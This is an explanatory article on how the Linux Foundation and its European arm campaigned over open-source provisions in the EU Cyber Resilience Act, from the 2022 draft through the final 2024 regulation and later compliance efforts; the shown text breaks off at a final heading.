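# Jim Zemlin, Linux Foundation Europe and Open Source in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

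## The Linux Foundation, its European arm and the draft Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The European Commission published the first draft on 15 September 2022, and by the following spring open-source developers were disputing it. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and pass on under its licence, and nearly every digital product contains some. When a company builds such code into a product and the code has a flaw, someone has to fix it, warn the users and answer to the authorities. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many of the best-known open-source projects, held that this duty belongs to the company selling the product. The draft did not make clear whether it might also fall on the people who had given the code away.

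### The foundation and its European arm

The Linux Foundation was formed in 2007, when the Open Source Development Labs and the Free Standards Group merged. Jim Zemlin has directed it from the start, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swimming with the Poets*. The foundation gives competing companies neutral ground to work on the same code. Besides the Linux operating system, its projects include Kubernetes, which runs programs across large numbers of servers, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. The Linux Foundation's *数字で見る* (2026), the Japanese edition of its yearly figures, lists 2,126 members and 100,182 active developers for 2025.

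Much of the money comes from those members, most of which are companies. Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project* puts gross revenue for 2025 at about $311 million, including $133 million from memberships and donations and $84 million from services to projects. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, received $8.41 million, or about 3% of the year's forecast spending.

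Paying members also have a say in how the foundation is run. Google's top-tier "platinum" membership comes with a board seat, as the Linux Foundation (2026) noted when Google renewed it. The next tier down elects representatives to the board, most recently from Panasonic Automotive Systems and Toshiba, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on the same day. The board members listed in the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) include people from Microsoft, Meta, Intel, Samsung, Huawei and OpenAI. Many such firms make products that the Cyber Resilience Act regulates, so the foundation was asking its own funders to take on duties when it wanted these to fall on product makers. The same firms also stood to gain, because their engineers write much of the code in the foundation's projects.

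Zemlin heads the organisation as executive director and sits on its board, but colleagues made most of the public case on the Cyber Resilience Act. Zemlin's letter to members in the 2025 annual report is largely about AI and does not mention the Act. The board's chair, Nithya Ruff, discusses it, writing that such rules force maintainers (the people who review changes to a project and publish its releases) and users of open source to know what is in their software and to commit to fixing critical flaws.

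Linux Foundation Europe opened on 14 September 2022, one day before the Commission published the draft Act. The timing looks like coincidence. Linux Foundation Europe (2022) gave other purposes in its launch announcement: to host projects in Europe, to help European projects and companies collaborate worldwide, and to involve a public sector that was making too little use of open collaboration. Ericsson, Accenture, Bosch, SAP and SUSE were among the first members, and the first planned project was software for digital wallets. Zemlin said in a short statement that the foundation could help raise European efforts to "de facto standards on a global scale". According to its website, Linux Foundation Europe is a separate legal entity, a private foundation under Belgian law with its seat in Brussels.

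Gabriele Columbro and Mirko Boehm did much of the talking for Linux Foundation Europe in 2023. Columbro was its general manager from the launch and also ran the Linux Foundation's project for financial software. *A New Chapter for Linux Foundation Europe Leadership* (Columbro, 2026) has since announced a change of leadership. Boehm joined in June 2023 as senior director for community development, while also teaching at the Technical University of Berlin. He had contributed to KDE, a desktop environment for Linux, for more than 25 years.

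The foundation has a dedicated security project, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Boehm (2023), in *Will the Cyber Resilience Act help the European ICT sector compete?*, traces it to the earlier Core Infrastructure Initiative and cites it as evidence that open-source developers saw the security problem before regulators did.

### From an upstream project to a router

*Understanding the Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide for developers (Ramaswami and Boehm, 2023), gives the example of a small piece of code that counts time and sends an alert. Volunteers and company engineers write the timer together in a public "upstream" project. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the timer for any purpose, and offers it "as is", with no warranty. A "downstream" firm that makes home routers downloads the timer for free and doesn't have to tell anyone.

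Suppose the firm uses the timer to log people out of the router's settings page after ten minutes, but the timer stops working once its counter passes a certain size. That flaw would be a nuisance in a kitchen appliance, but in the router it leaves the settings page open to an intruder. The router maker can notice this, but the upstream project cannot, because its members do not know that the router exists. Boehm makes the general point that a flaw becomes a vulnerability only in a particular system, with its own hardware and configuration, and that upstream developers often cannot get hold of the hardware.

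Boehm goes further and argues that the engineers best able to fix a bug usually work downstream. The people who can fix a graphics driver in the Linux kernel work for graphics-chip companies, have the confidential specifications, and send their fixes upstream. This argument is convincing for drivers but less so for the timer, whose developers probably know the code better than any router maker does. Ramaswami and Boehm themselves set out the reasoning for placing duties on developers, which is that developers know best how to fix their software and that one fix at the source is easier than thousands downstream.

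Whether a foundation could do the work instead depends partly on money. Foundations mostly do not employ the programmers. According to Boehm, the Linux Foundation had a 2022 budget of $243.57 million and over 950 projects. That averages about $250,000 per project, perhaps enough for a community manager and a couple of meetings. Many projects receive less than the average because donors tie their money to particular projects, and many have no funding at all.

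### How the EU makes a law

An EU law can start only with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each draft amendments. The two have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022). Negotiators for all three institutions agree on a common text in talks known as the trilogue. Parliament then votes on that text, and the Council adopts the same wording. Parliament voted on this law on 12 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), so critics of the draft had at most eighteen months to change it.

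An EU law has binding articles, preceded by numbered explanations called recitals. The recitals guide how courts and authorities read the articles but create no duty by themselves. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The AI Act, a second EU regulation then under negotiation, raised a related question about openly released AI models.

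### The Commission's case

The European Commission had strong reasons to act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) estimated that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021. It also said that products had widespread vulnerabilities, which makers patched inconsistently, and that buyers had too little information to choose secure products. In 2017 the WannaCry worm used a single flaw in Windows to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Attackers who exploited Kaseya's network administration software reached over 1,000 companies and forced a supermarket chain to close all 500 of its shops across Sweden. Both products were proprietary, but a flaw in an open-source library shared by thousands of products could spread in the same way.

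EU law at the time set no security requirements for most of these products. The Commission considered voluntary measures, and also rules covering only devices and the software inside them. It rejected both and chose to cover all software, reasoning that even a product nobody regards as critical can give an attacker a first foothold in a network. A supply chain is secure, it wrote, "only if all its components are cyber-secure". This is the Commission's hardest argument for an open-source advocate to answer, because every exempt component is a possible gap.

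The Commission's estimates also favoured the law. It expected companies to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year from fewer incidents, against total compliance costs of up to about €29 billion, or 2% of the market's turnover. These forecasts come from the law's own sponsor, but the savings could fall well short and still exceed the costs. The 176 respondents to the public consultation rated the chosen option 4.08 out of 5 for effectiveness, and producers rated it 3.85. The Commission's list of the groups it consulted includes manufacturers, trade associations, consumer organisations and academics, but not open-source projects and foundations as a group.

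Boehm did not dispute the diagnosis. Digital products were generally in bad shape, he wrote, and the damage to citizens and businesses was real.

### What the draft asked of a manufacturer

Most duties fell on the "manufacturer", which Article 3 defined as anyone who develops a product with digital elements, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". Giving software away therefore did not in itself exempt anyone from these duties. A product with digital elements could be a device, a program or a component supplied separately, as long as its foreseeable use involved a direct or indirect connection to a device or network.

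The router maker would first have to assess the security risks and take that assessment into account at every stage from design to maintenance. It would also have to take due care with third-party components, including the timer. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2022) set out the technical requirements: no known exploitable vulnerabilities at delivery, secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and free security updates. The company would have to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list covering at least the top-level components. The company would also have to handle vulnerabilities for the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter.

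The next step was the conformity assessment, which checked that a product met the rules before it carried the CE mark. The product's class determined who performed the assessment.

| Category in the draft | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Word processors, games, smart speakers | The manufacturer |
| Critical, class I | Browsers, password managers, ordinary routers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised EU standards, specifications or certification schemes; otherwise an outside body |
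| Critical, class II | Operating systems for servers, desktops and phones; industrial routers | Always an outside body |

The Commission's factsheet, *How the Cyber Resilience Act will work in practice* (2022), put 90% of products in the default category. The other 10% included some of the most important open-source software. Ramaswami and Boehm placed Linux, Android and Kubernetes in class II. They also told developers that every class I product would need an independent auditor, which overstated the draft. The mistake might have mattered little at first, because Article 24 also required class I products to go to an outside body where no suitable standards, specifications or schemes existed.

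After the sale, a manufacturer who learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the product had 24 hours to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The same deadline applied to incidents affecting the product's security. A manufacturer who found a flaw in an open-source component also had to tell whoever maintained it, though Article 11 did not require the manufacturer to include a fix.

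Fines for breaking the main obligations could reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. When setting a fine, authorities had to consider the offender's size and, for people who were not businesses, their economic situation. All of this also applied to the timer's developers if they counted as its manufacturer.

### Recital 10

The draft Cyber Resilience Act covered products supplied on the EU market in the course of a "commercial activity", so whether it covered open-source software depended on that term. Article 2 excluded medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and military products, but not open-source software. The exemption for open source was in Recital 10, where the European Commission wrote that the law should not apply to open-source programs "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity".

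The recital then listed possible signs of such activity: charging for the software, charging for technical support, providing a platform through which the maker earns money from other services, and using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The list suits a company that gives away an app and makes money from the data, but it is much harder to apply to the timer.

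The timer's maintainer might charge the router maker for occasional help. Paid support is on the list, but the draft did not settle whether it made only the support contract commercial or also the public release that everyone else downloads for free. Boehm proposed treating the release and the service as separate activities if people can use, change and redistribute the software without dealing with the business. That test would have solved the problem, but the draft did not include it.

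The list did not mention donations. Ramaswami and Boehm guessed that an individual who occasionally accepted them was "probably" outside the law, that someone with recurring donations from companies was likely inside it, and that a nonprofit foundation developing open source would likely have to comply. These were cautious readings by an interested party, but the draft gave foundations little basis for a more favorable one. Only the final law included the separate category of "open-source software steward".

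The largest difficulty was software written by company employees. Columbro raised the law on stage at KubeCon, the Kubernetes conference, in April 2023, and the developer news site DevClass noted in its report that many contributors work for commercial organisations. Boehm later wrote that most open-source software comes from developers in their day jobs. If "developed" in Recital 10 meant that the software had to be written non-commercially, the exemption would have excluded most of the software it was meant for. The articles suggested a narrower reading, since the test in Article 3 was only whether the supply was commercial, not who had paid the programmers. But a project that relied on that reading would have risked authorities in any of the 27 member states interpreting the word differently.

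## The 2023 campaign against the draft Cyber Resilience Act

On 17 April 2023, twelve open-source organisations sent an open letter about the draft to the European Parliament and the Council. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts over 400 open-source projects, led the effort, and Linux Foundation Europe co-signed. In the letter, which the Eclipse Foundation (2023) published in full, the signatories supported the Act's aim but warned that the text as written would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development. Their main complaint was that the EU was about to regulate open source, which they said makes up more than 70% of the software in Europe's digital products, without consulting its developers in any depth.

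They had a point about consultation, since the Commission's own list of the groups it had consulted did not include open-source projects. The 70% figure is weaker evidence because it describes code inside products, which any product security law will cover by regulating the companies that sell them. The dispute was over whether the law would also cover the upstream project, and the letter contained no wording to settle that.

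### Columbro at KubeCon

Columbro made the argument in an unscheduled keynote at KubeCon the same week. DevClass reported that he praised the Act's goals but said the draft could affect maintainers, foundations and possibly package managers, the services from which developers download components. He wanted the engineers in the audience to alert their employers' legal and public affairs departments.

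Columbro explained why he preferred the American approach in ITPro's *EU’s Cyber Resilience Act would benefit from US’ open source approach* (2023). The White House had just published a cybersecurity strategy under which open-source developers would not be held responsible for harm when a company builds their work into a commercial product. Columbro attributed the difference partly to institutions. After Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used open-source logging library, the White House could bring the Linux Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and the big vendors together on grounds of national security. The EU has no national security mandate, so the foundations had to deal with 27 governments.

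The foundation wanted the American principle, but that principle appeared in a non-binding strategy paper. The Commission had to write definitions that authorities could apply to particular cases, which is difficult when a project is partly commercial.

In Columbro's worst case, individual contributors would fear being "slapped with lawsuits" and stop publishing their code. The draft Act itself set duties that authorities would enforce with fines, while a separate EU directive on defective products governed claims for compensation. The two were connected because a manufacturer's failure to supply security updates could lead to a claim under that directive. Columbro was fairly optimistic, telling ITPro that he expected a positive outcome and DevClass that the foundation was hearing "positive things" from Brussels.

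### Two versions of the exemption

The Council and the Parliament's industry committee settled their negotiating positions on 19 July. The committee voted 61 to 1 for its text, with 10 abstentions, according to DevClass. Both texts changed the open-source exemption in Recital 10, but in nearly opposite directions.

The Council's amendments to the European Commission's proposal kept "commercial activity" as the test but applied it only to how someone supplies the software. Authorities were to ignore the circumstances of a product's development and how it was financed. This largely solved the problem of company employees writing most open-source code, because their salaries no longer mattered. Charging for support would still count as commercial if the price exceeded costs or the supplier sought a profit.

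Nicola Danti, the Italian member who steered the law through Parliament, had also set out to help. Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, ‘Danti’ report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility* covers the committee's April debate on his report. But the committee text that the European Parliament (2023) published in July required authorities to look at how people develop software as well as how they supply it. A new Recital 10a treated a "fully decentralised development model", in which no single company controls what enters the code, as a sign that a project was non-commercial. If a project's main contributors worked for companies, and those employees or their employers could decide which changes to accept, the project "should generally be considered to be of a commercial nature".

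Linux meets both descriptions. No single company controls the kernel, but companies pay most of its developers, and some of those developers decide which changes go in. The recital did not rank one description above the other. To be sure of the exemption, a project would have had to stop company engineers from approving changes, even though in many projects they know the code best.

Foundations therefore found the amendment inadequate. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that projects with corporate contributors would fall under the Act. Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's executive director, thought the committee had decided that "all open source foundations" should be responsible for the CE mark. The text did not say this explicitly. It exempted individual contributors and said that merely hosting code did not amount to supplying a product, but a commercial project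 still needed a manufacturer, and a foundation that managed the project was an obvious candidate. Milinkovich was happier with the amendments from a second committee, which covered the internal market.

Under Parliament's Recital 10b, accepting donations without seeking a profit was not commercial activity unless they came from companies and were "recurring in nature". A yearly grant from the router maker could therefore have brought the timer project under the Act, while a one-off gift of the same size would not have. The campaign's warning about recurring donations was accurate for Parliament's text, but not for the Council's, under which financing was irrelevant, or the Commission's original, which did not mention donations.

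### Errors in the foundation's explainer

The Linux Foundation's guide for developers, published on 8 September, mixed up these texts. Ramaswami and Boehm said they were working from the September 2022 draft, but their warning about recurring donations from companies matches Parliament's July 2023 text.

They also wrote that the European Parliament had introduced the Act, when the Commission had proposed it. They placed the open-source exemption in "Annex 10" instead of Recital 10, an error that matters because an annex, unlike a recital, is binding. The guide also misstated the rule on outside auditors for class I products, which Boehm described correctly later that month when he introduced a panel at the foundation's conference in Bilbao. According to notes by an attendee from the software consultancy Scott Logic, he said that a browser could use a standards-based check and that only the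 highest class needed an outside body.

The guide mentioned the "fully decentralized development model" as a possible exemption for some projects, but it left out the sentence about employed contributors, which was the main reason the amendment worried foundations.

### Bilbao and #FixTheCRA

Linux Foundation Europe (2023) launched its #FixTheCRA campaign at the Open Source Summit Europe in Bilbao and asked supporters to take their concerns to policymakers and industry leaders. Boehm moderated a panel there with five speakers: Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable branch of the Linux kernel; Cheuk Ting Ho of the Python Software Foundation; and one employee each of GitHub, Red Hat and Ericsson. All three companies had people on the Linux Foundation's board, so the panel was friendly to the foundation, but it was not uniformly hostile to the Act.

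Kroah-Hartman welcomed much of the draft. In *The impact of the Cyber Resilience Act on the open source ecosystem*, Boehm (2023) records him saying that some manufacturers had held security fixes for months or years without telling the upstream project, and that a duty to report would help. He also liked the requirement for regular updates. Like Boehm, he objected to asking upstream developers to judge risks in uses they cannot see. Because Linux is used in everything from keyboards to satellites and wind turbines, the kernel developers fix as many bugs as they can and release new versions quickly.

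This is a good argument against making an upstream project assess the risks of its software. Boehm added that the draft did not limit a maker's responsibility to the intended use, so a developer who wrote a module for toys might be responsible for its use in a nuclear power plant. The draft did refer to "foreseeable" use, which would probably rule out that example. That wording offers less protection to developers of general-purpose components, because the licence permits every use.

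The argument is weaker against the reporting duty, because a project can report an attack it has learned of without knowing all its other users. Kroah-Hartman said the 24-hour deadline would not work because some bugs take months to fix, but the deadline applied only to notifying the authorities. Phil Robb of Ericsson objected more convincingly that disclosing a flaw before a fix exists may expose devices to attack. Boehm himself thought confidential handling could solve this, and did not count it among the problems that would break the Act.

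Kroah-Hartman's most serious warning was about contributions. He said that around 80% of Linux's developers over the past twenty years had done the work as part of a paid job, and that some might stop contributing upstream if the law made them responsible for the code. Justin Colannino of GitHub said this could happen if a company's lawyers decided that contributing was risky and its engineers kept their improvements in a private copy. The company would then have to refit its changes every time the public version was updated. Companies would have had to weigh that extra work against a legal risk nobody could yet measure. The warning was plausible, but neither speaker offered evidence of a company that had already cut back its contributions.

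### "It Will Not Work"

The Linux Foundation published its most alarming statement on 21 September, without a named author. *Open Source and the CRA* (2023), subtitled "It Will Not Work", accuses the EU of trying to "place liability upstream in the open source project for downstream security issues". Boehm (2023) put it even more strongly in his slides for an October talk, *The impact of the CRA on the European ICT sector*, describing responsibility as lying with those who develop the software and "not downstream users or integrators".

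That was wrong about every draft then under discussion. The Commission's draft already made the company selling a router responsible for the router's security. Parliament wanted that company to handle flaws in open-source components throughout the support period and, where applicable, to send any fix back to the component's developer. The Council applied the duty to the whole product and all its components. None of these texts would have let the router maker pass its duties to the timer project. The danger was that the project might have separate duties towards users it had never heard of, and an "as is" clause in a licence cannot cancel duties under a regulation. Boehm also feared that manufacturers would try to push the work onto upstream developers anyway, and the drafts did not prevent them from trying.

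The post also predicted that only very large technology companies, mostly from outside the EU, could comply fully. Several of those companies are members of the foundation, so the argument was not made for their benefit. But the post gave no figures, and most products fell into the category that makers could assess themselves. The Council had also added measures to reduce the burden on small firms. The claim is more believable for nonprofit projects, because the Linux Foundation's average budget per project could hardly have covered an outside assessment of an operating system. The unsigned post also treated all the "current drafts" alike, although Boehm had acknowledged nine days earlier that the Council's amendments dealt with the classification of operating systems.

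Boehm argued more specifically that smaller European companies would be at a disadvantage, because a supply chain inside the EU would have to comply at every stage, while a foreign competitor would have to comply only when its finished product entered the EU. This would be a real cost for a European company that sells components to other European companies, but it would not apply to code taken free of charge from a project the Act does not cover.

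The last prediction was that much of the world's open-source software would soon be blocked in the EU or carry a notice that it was "not appropriate or approved" for the European market. FileZilla, a popular file-transfer program, announced that it would temporarily block downloads in protest, according to DevClass, and the head of the industry body OpenUK had heard of providers planning something similar. Blocking downloads would not have kept the code out of Europe, because anyone may redistribute it under the licence. Boehm expected Europeans to get it from commercial intermediaries instead, most of them based outside Europe. Clearly non-commercial projects had no legal reason to block downloads, so the prediction depended on how many projects would be too unsure of their legal position to take the risk.

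The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2023* repeated these warnings on another unsigned page. Zemlin's message in the report covers membership, events, training and AI, but does not mention the Act. No 2023 statement by him on the draft has been found.

### What the campaign asked for

The requests became more precise between April and September.

| Date in 2023 | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and ten others | Recognise what is particular to open source and avoid unintended harm to it |
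| | | Consult the open-source community while amending the law |
| | | Take account of the variety of open-source development practices |
| | | Set up a mechanism for continuing dialogue with the EU institutions |
| 12 September | Boehm | Align duties with the supply chain, so that each manufacturer answers for the intended use of its own product and no more |
| | | Never let the release of open-source software create duties towards unknown users; put them on the company that places a product on the market |
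| September, Bilbao | Kroah-Hartman | Create a level playing field for all software |
| | Ho (Python Software Foundation) | Do not punish projects for being open source |
| | Colannino (GitHub) | Regulate the deployment of software, not the sharing of it |
| | Laura Seay (Red Hat) | Make roles and responsibilities clear, and remember that compliance does not guarantee security |
| | Robb (Ericsson) | Add no friction to contributing, and invest the fines in upstream projects |

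The unsigned post of 21 September told readers to contact their members of Parliament and governments and to say that the Act would not improve security. It did not ask for any particular change to the Act.

Only Boehm's two demands came close to a legal rule. One, that releasing code should never create duties, went further than either the Council or Parliament. Both institutions wanted to keep some open-source software under the Act, such as a free program whose maker earns money from a connected service. If that demand were met, such a maker might avoid the Act by publishing its program under an open licence. Boehm answered that the service would remain a commercial activity and that all commercial actors would still have to comply. He did not explain who would be responsible for a flaw in the free program.

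### Replies from Bert Hubert and the lawmakers

The software developer Bert Hubert was a milder critic. In *The EU's new Cyber Resilience Act is about to tell us how* (March 2023), he called the Act "admirable in its goal". He agreed with the foundations that "commercial activity" was unclear. Later that year he wrote that nobody had found a clear EU definition, and the Commission's non-binding guide to product rules suggested only that "occasional" supplies by a nonprofit might be exempt, so a nonprofit that publishes releases regularly could not rely on it.

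The drafts already required manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" over the components they took from others, for instance by checking for known vulnerabilities and regular updates. Hubert's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023) proposed letting them meet this duty by joining industry coalitions that audit and improve important open-source projects. The companies earning money from the code would then pay for its security, and lawmakers would not have to decide which projects were organised enough to regulate. This had an advantage over the foundation's demands, which protected upstream projects from new duties but, apart from Robb's idea about fines, brought them no money. Hubert admitted that his proposal left a gap, because some open-source programs, such as the email client Thunderbird, reach users directly, with no manufacturer in between to do the checking. Boehm's rule on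 releases has the same gap.

In early 2023, before the campaign began, the Act's drafters at the Commission said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that they wanted to affect open source as little as possible, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*. If that was their aim, they and the foundations disagreed more about whether the exemption's wording achieved its purpose than about the purpose itself.

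By 14 November, Boehm was reporting signs that the EU was reviewing the text in response to the criticism. Negotiators reached a deal about two weeks later. In a statement accompanying the European Parliament's announcement, Danti said that Parliament had "addressed the concerns of the open-source community". Some critics largely agreed. Hubert added a note to his post that the deal appeared to have substantially met his concerns. OpenForum Europe, which had signed the April letter, welcomed "major improvements" in how the Act applied to open source in *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023).

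## Open source in the final Cyber Resilience Act and its use since 2024

The negotiators' deal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which entered into force on 10 December 2024. It largely follows the Council's position on open source and drops Parliament's passages on decentralised development and on employees who approve changes. Under Recital 18, authorities should consider whether the supplier earns money from the software and ignore how people developed it and who paid for the work.

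The recital also addresses several worries from 2023. A project does not become commercial merely because manufacturers give it money or code, or because it makes regular releases, which Hubert had feared might count against a nonprofit. A nonprofit's development work does not count as commercial if all its earnings after costs go to nonprofit aims. The Act does not apply to people or companies that contribute code to someone else's project.

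Most of this protection is in the recitals, while the binding test in Article 3 is still whether a product is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". But an authority that wanted to regulate an unpaid project would now have to argue against very explicit wording, so developers are much better protected than they were under the draft's Recital 10.

### Outside the law, steward or manufacturer

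The law does not cover the volunteers who publish the timer from the earlier example, even if the router maker gives them a grant every year and lets its engineers approve changes to the timer.

Maintainers' legal position is less certain if they earn money from their work. Under Recital 15, charging more for support than it actually costs can be a sign of commercial activity. So can accepting donations that exceed a project's costs, unless there is no intention of making a profit. The final text does not adopt Boehm's test for separating paid support from the free release, so the position of a maintainer who lives on support contracts is still unclear.

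The Linux Foundation's role in Kubernetes fits the new category of open-source software steward. Article 3 defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. A company can therefore be a steward, but an individual cannot. Under Recital 19, regular funding or code from manufacturers is evidence that a component is intended for commercial use. This support does not make the project itself commercial, but it helps make the organisation behind it a steward.

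Red Hat sells a version of Kubernetes under its own brand, which makes it the manufacturer of that version. It takes on the full set of manufacturer's duties, even though much of the code is the same as in the original. An organisation can be a steward for one program and a manufacturer for another, according to OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers*.

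Recital 20 also protects the package managers that Columbro had worried about at KubeCon. Hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it on the market.

### What a steward has to do

Article 24 requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of flaws. The steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product law) and show them the policy if they give reasons for asking.

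A steward's reporting duties are narrower than a manufacturer's. A steward must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must report a severe incident, and warn users, only where the incident affects systems it provides for development, such as a code server. Article 24 refers to the paragraphs of Article 14 that create these duties but not to those that set the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. A cautious steward will probably meet the manufacturers' deadlines, though the text does not clearly require it.

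A steward does not have to carry out a conformity assessment or guarantee years of updates, and under Recital 19 it may not put the CE mark on the software. The Linux Foundation can plausibly meet a steward's duties even on its small average budget per project. Stewards are also exempt from the fines in Article 64 for any infringement, and under Recital 120 member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. This reassures volunteers and donors but leaves authorities few ways to press a steward that neglects its policy.

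### What manufacturers owe upstream projects

Article 13 puts the main responsibility on the company that sells the product. The router maker must exercise due diligence over every component, including free ones that nobody has placed on the market commercially. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE mark, looking at the history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, or running extra tests. The timer has no CE mark, so the router maker would have to rely on the other checks.

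If the router maker finds a flaw in the timer, it must tell the maintainers and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must now share that too, which addresses Kroah-Hartman's complaint in Bilbao about companies that kept fixes to themselves. On the podcast Open Source Security (2025), Columbro called the new duty one of the Act's really positive aspects. But the duty has a loophole, because a manufacturer may share "code or documentation", and a maintainer who receives only a description still has to write the patch.

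Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software. Manufacturers, users and public bodies could start or pay for such an attestation, so developers need not bear the cost. This is close to Hubert's proposal that the companies using the code should pay to audit it. However, Article 25 does not require the Commission to create a programme or any company to pay for one.

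The final Act also makes a concession to companies that sell open-source products. It renamed the draft's two "critical" classes "important" and kept "critical" for a separate list. Makers of proprietary products in the higher important class need an outside assessment or a European certificate. Under Article 32(5), makers of open-source products in either class can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation, which lets outsiders check their work. This removes a cost that the campaign had feared for operating systems and Kubernetes.

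### The 2023 demands and who can take credit

| Demand in 2023 | Made by | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the open-source community and set up a continuing dialogue | April open letter | Met for later work: Article 9 requires consultation, with sessions at least once a year |
| Create no duties through the release of code | Boehm | Mostly met where nobody monetises the code, though stewards have light duties |
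| Make manufacturers answer only for the intended use | Boehm | Not met: Article 13 also covers "reasonably foreseeable use" |
| Regulate deployment, not sharing | Colannino | Largely met by Recitals 18 and 20 |
| Make roles clear | Seay | Partly met: Article 3 defines stewards, but paid support remains a grey area |
| Add no friction to contributing | Robb | Met in law: contributors to other people's projects are outside the Act |
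| Invest the fines in upstream projects | Robb | Not met: Recital 122 asks states only to consider spending fines on cybersecurity |

Consultation has visibly changed. Mike Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's projects, complained to TFiR in Bilbao that the drafters had consulted nobody who knew about open source. The Commission has since reported back to developers in person. In the European Commission's FOSDEM conference talk, *Implementing the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an official recalled an earlier talk called "the regulators are coming" and said that they were now here.

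The Linux Foundation was one of many organisations asking for changes. The Eclipse Foundation led the April letter, and the Open Source Initiative and OpenForum Europe were also active. FOSS Force's *Bad News for Open Source* (2023) lists the Apache Software Foundation and GitHub among the objectors and mentions a joint letter from four industry associations. In *OSS and the CRA* (2025), Bursell credits about two years of lobbying by the open-source community as a whole, although he co-chairs a working group at the Linux Foundation's security project.

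The timing also limits how much credit the foundation can claim. The Council had already decided in July 2023 that financing should not matter, so the #FixTheCRA campaign, which began that September, cannot have influenced the decision, though the April letter may have. The origin of the steward category is harder to trace, because none of the demands in the table asked for it. Columbro told Open Source Security that the foundations' joint work helped turn the regulators' decent understanding of foundations into a legal role. He also said that the foundations had started late and that nobody can speak for all of open source. His account is plausible, but he was a participant, and the final negotiations took place in private.

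### From opposing the Act to helping people comply

On 31 January 2025, Linux Foundation Europe and OpenSSF announced a joint initiative to help people comply with the Act, sixteen months after the Linux Foundation had declared that the Act would not work. Linux Foundation Europe (2025) promised security specifications, guidance and tools for maintainers, manufacturers and stewards. Boehm said the foundation felt responsible for reducing friction for maintainers and manufacturers. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, was "excited" about the Act and said responsibility rightly fell on commercial entities. The foundation had argued for that all along, so its change of tone mostly reflects a change in the law.

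Ericsson, GitHub and Red Hat, whose employees had criticised the draft on the Bilbao panel, endorsed the initiative. The announcement does not quote Zemlin.

The Eclipse Foundation leads a separate effort, the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group. A white paper presented by the foundation explains the steward's obligations and argues that the Act was designed around traditional manufacturing and software supply chains. Both efforts explain the same new role to many of the same organisations.

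The Linux Foundation has also offered to act as steward for projects without one. OpenSSF promises them legal and administrative support and says it will try to "absorb the legal complexity". This could help projects that companies are already pressing for documents. But the offer describes developers of non-commercial projects as responsible for "essential security practices", which overstates their legal obligations. The essential requirements bind manufacturers, and a project does not need a steward.

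OpenSSF's publications differ on this point. Bursell told developers that they might well be neither stewards nor manufacturers. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) states that most of the open-source community will qualify under the steward framework. Bursell's description is closer to the Act, because individuals cannot be stewards and many projects have no organisation behind them. The difference matters when the foundation invites projects to join, since a developer who wrongly expects to have duties under the Act has more reason to accept.

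Robinson has spoken about the Act more often than Zemlin. He was the guest on The New Stack's September 2025 podcast episode *How the EU’s Cyber Act Burdens Lone Open Source Developers*, where he worried about people whose personal projects end up in cars and energy systems. ITdaily's *Europe’s turn* (2025), a report on the foundation's Amsterdam summit that August, also takes its remarks on the Act from Robinson. It quotes Zemlin on the economic value of open source, on AI and on the continuing need for foundations.

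Kroah-Hartman has become more positive about the Act, though he had already welcomed much of the draft in Bilbao. According to Briefly's *Kroah-Hartman explains Cyber Resilience Act for open source*, he told an audience in Paris that the Act was "a good thing" for contributors and maintainers. He now belongs to an expert group on the Act, so he has a part in making it work.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and is the only person working on it full-time. ITdaily reports that 47 car brands use curl and that none of the big brands invest in it. Columbro recalled Stenberg joking at a summit that manufacturers now send him compliance questions and should pay him for the answers. The Act gives every manufacturer a reason to send such questions, but it doesn't require Stenberg to answer them merely because a manufacturer uses his code.

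The Act does not fund the maintenance of important open-source software. Columbro sees public money as part of the solution, and Linux Foundation Europe supports a proposal, led by GitHub and OpenForum Europe, for an EU fund of about €250 million for this work.

### How many companies are ready

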